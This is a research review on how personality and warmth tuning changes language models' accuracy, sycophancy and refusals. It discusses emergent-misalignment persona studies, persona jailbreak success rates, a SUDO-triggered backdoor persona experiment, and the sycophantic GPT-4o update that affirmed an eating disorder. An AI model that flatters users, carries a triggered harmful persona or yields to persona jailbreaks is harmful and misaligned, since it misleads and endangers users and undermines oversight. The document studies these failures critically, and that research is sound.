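Before any fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. Kind people often soften bad news or let a mistake pass, so kind wording and softened truths appear together in that text. A model fine-tuned to write kindly may therefore start to soften truths too, even if the kind replies in its fine-tuning data were accurate. This explanation could apply to the warmth study, in which Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep every factual detail when it rewrote the replies.

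The pattern of errors fits this explanation fairly well. Training for warmth added the most errors when the user was sad, which is when people are most likely to soften the truth, and high stakes made no difference. A warm system prompt also raised errors in models with unchanged weights, as expected if those models already associated warmth with softening the truth. But people presumably soften truths for those they are close to, and a user's closeness to the model made no significant difference. Kindness also doesn't normally make people worse at trivia, yet the warm models made more errors on plain TriviaQA questions.

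*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that, for malice, the association comes from human text. Vetter and colleagues compared four open-weight models before and after training that made them broadly misaligned. The training strengthened internal features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open pre-training corpus for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. However, a document can match a feature without having created it, and a similar search for warmth might find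 something different.

A direct test would be to continue pre-training two copies of a model, one on text that is kind and exact, such as good doctors' letters to patients, and the other on text that is kind and evasive, then give both the same warmth training. The first copy should lose less accuracy if the errors come from kindness and evasiveness occurring together in pre-training text, while both should lose about the same if fine-tuning itself causes the errors.

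### Character inference

Pre-training teaches a model to write as many kinds of speaker. On this explanation, fine-tuning makes it write more like whichever speaker would most plausibly have produced the training examples, and the rest of that speaker's behavior comes along. Bayes' rule expresses the idea. If c is a possible character and D is the set of training examples, then

p(c | D) ∝ p(c) · p(D | c)

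where p(c) is the weight of the character before training and p(D | c) is the probability that this character would write the examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with 97% of its weight on a competent speaker, 2% on a careless one and 1% on a malicious one, and that these speakers give bad advice in 1%, 30% and 60% of their answers. After one piece of bad advice, the competent speaker is still the likeliest, at 45%. After five, the malicious speaker has 94%.

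Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) suggests why it might produce a similar result. Strengthening a bad character that the model already has makes the bad answers in the training data more probable, which is what training rewards. The OpenAI team trained GPT-4o on question-and-answer data in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. They then tested the models on 44 prompts about other subjects. The models trained on correct answers stayed aligned, while those trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

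The type of wrong answer used in training also affected the model's character. Obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, and models trained on them gave more satirical or absurd replies. Models trained on subtly wrong answers were slightly more misaligned and joked less. Character inference can explain this difference, since a comedian might write the cartoonish answers but would be unlikely to write the subtle ones.

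OpenAI also trained versions of its reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for wrong answers. These models became misaligned too, although the reward was only a number and gave them no examples of a villain's style to imitate. Some of them referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Adding the feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. A character can therefore make a model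 less safe without making it less accurate. Several of the other features respond to genres, such as fan fiction and scathing reviews, so characters can't be sharply separated from types of text.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, researchers made the character explicit in the training data by having GPT-5 answer 6,000 user questions in each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance) as an evil, a sycophantic and a hallucinating assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the answers with SFT for three passes through the data. For comparison, they trained the same models on the wrong answers from OpenAI's study. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the trained models' replies from 0 to 100, separately for malicious or illegal intent and for the trait.

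Training on evil answers produced strong misalignment and left MMLU scores nearly unchanged. Training on wrong answers produced almost no misalignment, though it lowered MMLU scores in every group of subjects. The researchers conclude that a stable disposition spreads across subjects, and that corrupted knowledge does not explain the misbehavior.

The near-zero result for wrong answers conflicts with OpenAI's result for the same kind of data. GPT-4o is probably much larger than these two models, but size can't fully explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which 14-billion-parameter models reached 40% misalignment. Different judges and training settings may explain the rest.

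The comparison supports character inference less than it seems to. GPT-5's evil answers are openly malicious, so a model can become evil by imitating them, without inferring a character. Only the wrong answers leave the character unstated, and the models trained on them did not become evil. The best evidence for inference is therefore OpenAI's, where models trained on wrong advice gave answers that included crimes.

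The three characters also made models easier to jailbreak. The researchers wrote prompts to suit each character and tested them with 100 harmful instructions, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the reply gave usable steps or code.

| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
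| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 81% | 45% | 81% |

These increases are large, but the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on ordinary answers, and harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. Testing the evil prompts on the sycophantic model, and the sycophantic prompts on the evil model, would show whether a jailbreak has to match the personality a model was trained toward or whether any unusual framing works on the trained models.

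In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on 500 examples that began with a trigger, such as the word SUDO, and showed the bad character, plus 500 with the same questions, no trigger and normal answers. The bad character appeared when the trigger was present and stayed near its original level otherwise. Without the trigger, the models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. With it, the matching jailbreaks succeeded 44% to 95% of the time. Li and colleagues gave their trained models a trait instruction at test time, which could work like such a trigger. If so, those models might behave almost normally without the instruction.

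Character inference fits several earlier findings. Models that learned to play villains refused fewer harmful requests than models that learned to play scientists, and ten harmless conversations with an "absolutely obedient" character removed most refusals. It also fits inoculation prompting, where an instruction in the training prompt explains the flattery, so less of it needs to be attributed to the speaker's character. It fits less well with a result from Merzouk and colleagues, whose model learned to agree that it insults people and then complied with fewer harmful requests. Character inference doesn't predict much if it can also explain this drop in compliance, by assuming that a disagreeable person likes to refuse.

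Training two models on identical text attributed to different speakers would distinguish character inference from co-occurrence. One model would train on warm replies labeled as coming from a doctor known for candor, and the other on the same replies labeled as coming from a flatterer. If the wording alone causes the loss of accuracy, both models should lose the same amount when tested without the labels. If the speaker matters, the model trained on the flatterer's replies should lose more.

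### The assistant as one character among many

A chatbot's ordinary helpful manner is also a character, and training for a personality may move a model away from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where this character lies among the others a model can adopt. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differed most.

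The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator lie at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster lie at the other. The models' default replies are almost at the extreme of the consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation on default replies minus the average over the roles, the same kind of difference as a steering vector.

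When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, conscientious, methodical and calm appeared at the Assistant's end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. They also steered two base models, Gemma and Llama, toward the Assistant and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". With steering, both models' completions more often included friendly, kind or helpful traits. Outgoing or anxious traits became less common in Gemma's completions, and creative or curious traits became less common in Llama's.

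These traits closely match those Li and colleagues found helpful for reasoning: high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism. One reading is that their trait gaps measure distance from the Assistant. Instruction tuning taught the model to answer questions in the Assistant's manner, so a model that learns to be careless or hostile moves further from the way it answers well. This would explain why all twenty trained 8B models scored below the original, but not why the anxious 8B models beat the calm ones.

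The axis also affects safety. Prompts that assign a harmful persona succeeded in 65% to 89% of cases, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona, and steering toward the Assistant made them succeed much less often. Lu and colleagues then tried a gentler method, activation capping, which acts only when a reply drifts too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to unit length, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, an activation at 8 stays at 8 and one at 2 is raised to 5. Capping 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

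Emotional conversations move a model along the axis even without a jailbreak attempt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code and writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Sad messages in the warmth study may have had a similar effect, which would explain why sadness increased the warm models' errors.

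There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, Llama's default manner is already close to traits such as patience, diplomacy and supportiveness, so warmth alone hardly departs from it, though speaking like a closest friend may. Second, distance along the axis doesn't determine how a character behaves. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful replies as a demon. Researchers could test the explanation by capping a warm model's activations and repeating the factual questions with sad users. If the extra errors remained, drift from the Assistant would not be their cause.

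### Shared internal directions

Refusal seems to depend on a small part of a model's activations, so a trait vector that overlaps with that part would change refusal as a by-product. Let v be the vector for a trait and r a direction that makes the model refuse. Adding α·v to the activations changes their component along r by

α · ⟨v, r⟩ / ‖r‖

which is zero if v and r are at right angles. If they overlap, a researcher can subtract the shared part:

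v′ = v − ( ⟨v, r⟩ / ⟨r, r⟩ ) · r

Steering with v′ should then change the trait and leave refusal alone, unless later layers mix the two again.

The evidence so far suggests that the overlap between v and r depends on the trait. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, adding the hallucination vector during training preserved refusals at strengths where the models still hallucinated nearly all the time, which is what a large overlap would produce. The sycophancy vector had small and mixed effects on refusal, and in a separate experiment random directions sometimes helped as much as a sycophancy feature. Measuring the angle between v and r would be a better test than these effects on behavior.

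*Steering at the Source* looks for attention heads that different personality traits share. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words to the current one, and each layer has many. The researchers computed vectors for six characters (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each head by how much it contributed to each character's vector. In each model, three heads in a single layer scored highest for all six characters. Switching off the top-scoring heads in Qwen sharply weakened the characters, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

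If all six characters depend on the same attention heads, training that changes those heads to make a model warmer could also change its honesty. It might not, because one head can write different vectors for different characters. The experiments measured coherence, knowledge, fluency and instruction following, so they don't show whether the heads also affect refusal. In two larger models, the important heads were spread over several layers, so the characters may share fewer of them.

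In the same study, strong steering toward a character quickly made the text incoherent, but MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every character except the hallucinating one. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a personality change has left a model undamaged, though several of the studies above rely on it. In 20 of 24 comparisons, steering only the three heads gave a better balance of character and coherence than steering anywhere else the researchers tried. But when they strengthened the evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character, steering the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores more than steering the residual stream did. They take this as a sign that harmful behavior partly overlaps with the circuits for facts and instructions.

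Shared directions are compatible with the two explanations from human text, since anything a model learns from that text must be represented somehow in its activations. They also give trainers a way to intervene. A trainer could teach warmth while holding the activations along r, or along a direction for factual accuracy, at their original values. If the side effects disappeared, that would mean the overlap between directions caused them, wherever the overlap came from.

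### Side effects of tuning itself

Some changes may have nothing to do with personality. Fine-tuning on short social replies can change the form or length of a model's answers whichever trait is trained. This is consistent with the jump on CommonsenseQA after training on BIG5-CHAT, the losses on MMLU and TruthfulQA in the 70B SFT models, and the collapse of GSM8K scores in the 8B models. Much of the loss of accuracy in Shi and colleagues' small models also occurred without any warm tone.

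OpenAI found a mild form of this in a much larger model. After 5 to 10 steps of SFT on harmless data written by people, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned replies. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already had the narrow fault of suggesting suicide to users unprompted, and training on harmless human data made this worse.

Light tuning can also reverse misalignment. OpenAI's model trained on insecure code had a misalignment score in the teens, which fell to almost zero after 35 training steps on secure code, or to 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice instead. This is easier to explain if the model returned to a character it still had than if the tuning repaired damaged abilities.

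Several results can't be side effects of tuning alone. If they were, the same kind and amount of tuning should have the same effect whatever the trait. But high-conscientiousness models beat low-conscientiousness ones in every comparison by Li and colleagues, and the cold models avoided most of the errors that warm ones made. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, training on wrong answers lowered MMLU scores, but training on evil answers to the same kinds of questions did not, so the content of the answers must have made the difference.

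To separate the effects of fine-tuning itself from those of the personality, a researcher could add a control model trained on neutral replies of the same length and give every model each test in both multiple-choice and written form. If a model's score drops in only one format, the training is more likely to have changed how the model answers than what it knows.

### The human parallel

Li and colleagues write that their models mirror links between the Big Five and reasoning ability in people, citing a 1997 meta-analysis and a 2004 study. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) have since combined 272 samples totaling 162,636 people in *Personality and Intelligence*. They note that the 1997 meta-analysis based its correlations of general intelligence with openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness on only three to six studies each.

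A correlation can be turned into a gap like the one between a high-trait and a low-trait model. Li and colleagues called the top third of their Facebook posts high in a trait and the bottom third low. On a bell curve, the average member of the top third lies 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. If r is the correlation and IQ has a standard deviation of 15, the expected difference between the two thirds is

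2 · 1.09 · 15 · r ≈ 33 · r

The table compares this difference with the trait gap in the 70B models after SFT.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence in people | High third minus low third, IQ points | Trait gap in the 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .17 | +5.6 | +1.6 pp |
| Conscientiousness | −.02 | −0.7 | +4.0 pp |
| Extraversion | −.01 | −0.3 | −1.1 pp |
| Agreeableness | .00 | 0.0 | +3.2 pp |
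| Neuroticism | −.08 | −2.6 | −2.5 pp |

The sizes of effects measured in IQ points and percentage points can't be compared, but the order of the traits can. In people, openness has the strongest link with intelligence, and neuroticism is the only other trait with a noticeable link. In the models, conscientiousness and agreeableness matter most, though they have essentially no link with intelligence in people. Only neuroticism clearly matches, and its effect had the opposite sign in the 8B models. If the parallel is meant to be about cognitive ability, it fails for most of the traits.

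Parts of the same broad trait can correlate with intelligence in opposite directions. Within conscientiousness, Anglim and colleagues found that a liking for order correlates negatively with intelligence (−.04 to −.07), while a sense of competence correlates slightly positively (.05). Within extraversion, sociable people score a little lower and assertive people a little higher. *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), which covers millions of people, also finds that some parts of conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism correlate considerably with particular abilities. Language models might show similar differences between the parts of a trait, but Li and colleagues trained whole traits, so their results can't show this. For agreeableness, a small study points the other way. In *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, Colom and Shih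 Ma (2024) tested 299 Spanish university students and found a correlation of −0.24 between an agreeableness factor and general ability.

The parallel works better for achievement at school and work. Anglim and colleagues note that conscientiousness is important there, even though it has almost no link with intelligence, and they mention the idea that conscientious people make up for lower ability with effort. A benchmark score also depends on more than ability, because a model may fail to give an answer it has learned. A conscientious model might then resemble a diligent student more than a clever one. But diligence helps people largely through months of study, which a model answering one question can't do. At most it can work through the problem more carefully, which would fit the SFT models showing trait gaps on GSM8K but not on MathQA.

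If personality affects other behavior in models as it does in people, it probably does so through co-occurrence in text or character inference. Human text may teach models the stereotype of a conscientious person, who is competent in most stories, rather than how conscientious people score on tests. Training separate models for orderliness and for competence would distinguish these possibilities. The orderly model should reason slightly worse than a disorderly one if models follow the human data, and better if they follow the stereotype.

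## Reports from deployed chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. The update was partly meant to improve the model's default personality, so it is relevant here, but it is harder to interpret than a laboratory study. A company usually makes several changes in one release, and outsiders cannot repeat the training with one of them left out. They have to rely on the developer's own account, the scores it chooses to publish and users' complaints.

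### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. The user told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this. ChatGPT wrote affirmations such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, and had relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), has more about the training. OpenAI begins with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring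 responses more likely. If the signals combine as a weighted sum, the total reward for a response y is

R(y) = w₁·r₁(y) + w₂·r₂(y) + …

where each r is one signal's score and each w is its weight. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula or the weights, but it does write that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

The April update combined several changes, including changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

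An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for user ratings, the candid reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4. The change in weights alone reverses the result, even though nobody asked for flattery.

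OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

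OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against a few people's unease. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

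OpenAI then promised to treat personality, hallucination, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer new models to volunteers first, and describe known limitations when it announces an update. The posts contain no before-and-after scores for judging these procedural commitments.

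### What the episode can show about trait training

OpenAI did not train GPT-4o toward a Big Five profile, and it had no high-agreeableness and low-agreeableness versions to compare. The new signal rewarded whatever users approved of, which need not correspond to any one trait. We therefore can't infer from the episode how much sycophancy a given amount of agreeableness or warmth produces, or even whether the change in personality caused the sycophancy. A reward for users' approval could make a model both warmer and more likely to agree with users without either change causing the other.

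The episode is better evidence about testing. The model passed a broad set of tests even though it had become much more likely to endorse what users said, as happened with the warm models in the laboratory study. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, if users enjoy agreement, a test of what they enjoy will favor the more sycophantic model.

OpenAI writes that its emergency change to the system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. A prompt doesn't alter the weights, so instructions alone could change at least some of the new behavior, although OpenAI gives no measurement of how much.

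### Warmer releases and the evidence behind them

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users complained that it was too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality. OpenAI named no test and gave no score in the announcement, so the claim rests on its word. It also didn't define "sycophancy", and Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that it didn't explain how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. A test that counts how often a model accepts false statements would not detect praise such as "Good question".

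OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reports tests of the GPT-5 version dated August 15, the day of the warmer rollout. That version avoided disallowed replies in 50.7% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance on ChatGPT and in 27.3% of those with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The version that replaced it on October 3 scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI doesn't report the same tests for GPT-5 before August 15, so the weakness may predate the warmer personality. The company also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which would exaggerate the improvement. It doesn't report a sycophancy score for either version.

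For the October version, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts to help the model recognize distress, respond with care and direct people to real-world help. If OpenAI's tests are sound, a model can be caring without encouraging dependence. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the October version's hallucination rate was 52%, compared with 49% for the August version. The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so the increase is probably real but small. It is in the same direction as the warmth result, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions.

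GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025. OpenAI introduced its Instant version as warmer by default, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025). The table gives the share of replies without disallowed content, where higher is safer, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
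|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Harassment | 68.3% | 74.5% | 83.6% |
| Hate | 74.0% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Jailbreak attempts | 68.3% | 85.0% | 97.6% |

Compared with the October version, the new model resisted jailbreaks better and wrote less hateful and harassing text. It did worse on emotional reliance, where its failure rate rose from 1.4% to 5.5%, and on mental health, where it rose from 5.6% to 11.7%. These results suggest that a warmer model might resist hostile users but give in to lonely or troubled ones. They don't establish this, because OpenAI also changed how the model reasons and follows instructions, and doesn't report how many conversations each test contains. In early measurements on live traffic, the new model also did worse on emotional reliance but slightly better on mental health, both with low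 statistical confidence.

Scores can't be compared between the two addenda. The same August version scores 50.7% on emotional reliance in the first and 68.8% in the second, and its jailbreak result falls from at least 92.6% in every category to 68.3% overall. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. In *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, Willison complained that the company gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

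xAI did publish sycophancy scores for a release that it had tuned for personality. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company describes using reinforcement learning to optimize the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other reasoning models judging the responses. Users preferred the result to the previous production model 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons. The next table comes from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), and lower is better.

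| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning before it answers | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty on MASK | 43% | 49% | 46% |

In the sycophancy test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4.1 went along with these suggestions about three times as often as Grok 4. The rise on MASK is less certain. With 1,000 questions, a rise of 6 percentage points is more than chance would usually produce, but a rise of 3 is not.

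xAI writes in the same card that training the model to be less sycophantic reduced its sycophancy. This can be true if the comparison is with an earlier stage of Grok 4.1, in which case the final model kept part of a larger increase. The card doesn't include a score for that earlier stage.

xAI also reports fewer hallucinations in Grok 4.1. That comparison uses a different baseline, Grok 4 Fast, and both models could search the web while answering requests for information. A model may well look up facts more accurately and still agree when a user proposes a wrong one. Grok 4.1 is the closest match among these releases to the laboratory finding that warm models do worst when users are mistaken. But xAI also changed the training data between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, and it did not release a version without the personality tuning.

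### What users report

Users' accounts are another source of evidence, one that developers don't control. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They took 73 search terms from research papers on sycophancy, and on January 1, 2026 collected the matching posts from the previous six months. The collection contained 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 people. They read a selection closely, grouped what they found into themes, and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was in the whole collection.

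The complaints range from irritating praise at the start of replies to serious harm. One person with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and so kept the anxiety going. Another lost all motivation for a project after realizing that ChatGPT's confidence in it was flattery. Some users ran crude experiments. One proposed bad business ideas for a startup to see whether the model would object, and reported that it supported all of them. Others compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or asked the same question in different ways and got contradictory replies.

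About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy, and about 10% expressed positive ones. Some of the people who valued the validation were dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't simply remove sycophancy. They suggest varying how agreeable a model is by subject, for example by making it more careful about health and safety.

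These percentages are not rates among ChatGPT's users. People who have noticed flattery are more likely to post about it, and Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words like "sycophantic" and "flattery". They also searched for "letter", "press" and "conversation", which must bring in many unrelated posts. They left the unrelated posts out of their close reading, but the percentages come from word counts over the whole collection, and a count of positive words can't reliably show whether the writer was pleased with the flattery or with something else. Noshin and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists may miss some of what users mean, and that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more technical than most people.

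Users can also be wrong about when the model changed. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May became too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that it released and withdrew a sycophantic update in April. The study is useful because it describes kinds of failure that developers could test for, but it can't establish how often they happen or whether a change in personality caused them.

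### Scores for separate personality settings

ChatGPT users can now choose a personality, which ought to make it easier to compare personalities. In November 2025 Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, listed seven alternatives to the default: professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, cynical and nerdy. Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the model has the same capabilities under all of them and only the style of its replies differs. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported that OpenAI makes the same claim about the controls for adjusting the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

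Simo gives no measurements to support this. Neither do the two OpenAI addenda or xAI's model card, all from 2025, which report one set of scores for each model and none for its personality settings. Laboratory results give reason to doubt the claim, because a warm system prompt alone raised error rates in several models. Some of the Reddit users also felt that the customization options made the model less intelligent, and stopped using AI for emotional matters. Simo writes that people want more empathy when they discuss health, a subject where warmth training added many errors. OpenAI could test the claim without training anything, by running SimpleQA and a sycophancy test once under each setting.

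The nerdy setting had the unintended effect of making ChatGPT mention goblins more often. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and after the launch of GPT-5.1 the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. By March 2026 some users were seeing goblins in almost every conversation. OpenAI found they were especially common among people who had chosen the nerdy setting, and traced them to a reward signal in training that favored mentions of such creatures.

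OpenAI retired the setting that month, and mentions of goblins became rarer. They increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had a nerdy setting, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from*. A habit that OpenAI had rewarded for one personality thus appeared in a later model's ordinary replies without a prompt calling for it. This means that a personality setting can affect people who never chose it, if the developer also trains the model to perform that personality. Mentioning goblins is a harmless quirk of style, however, and the case is not evidence about honesty or refusal.
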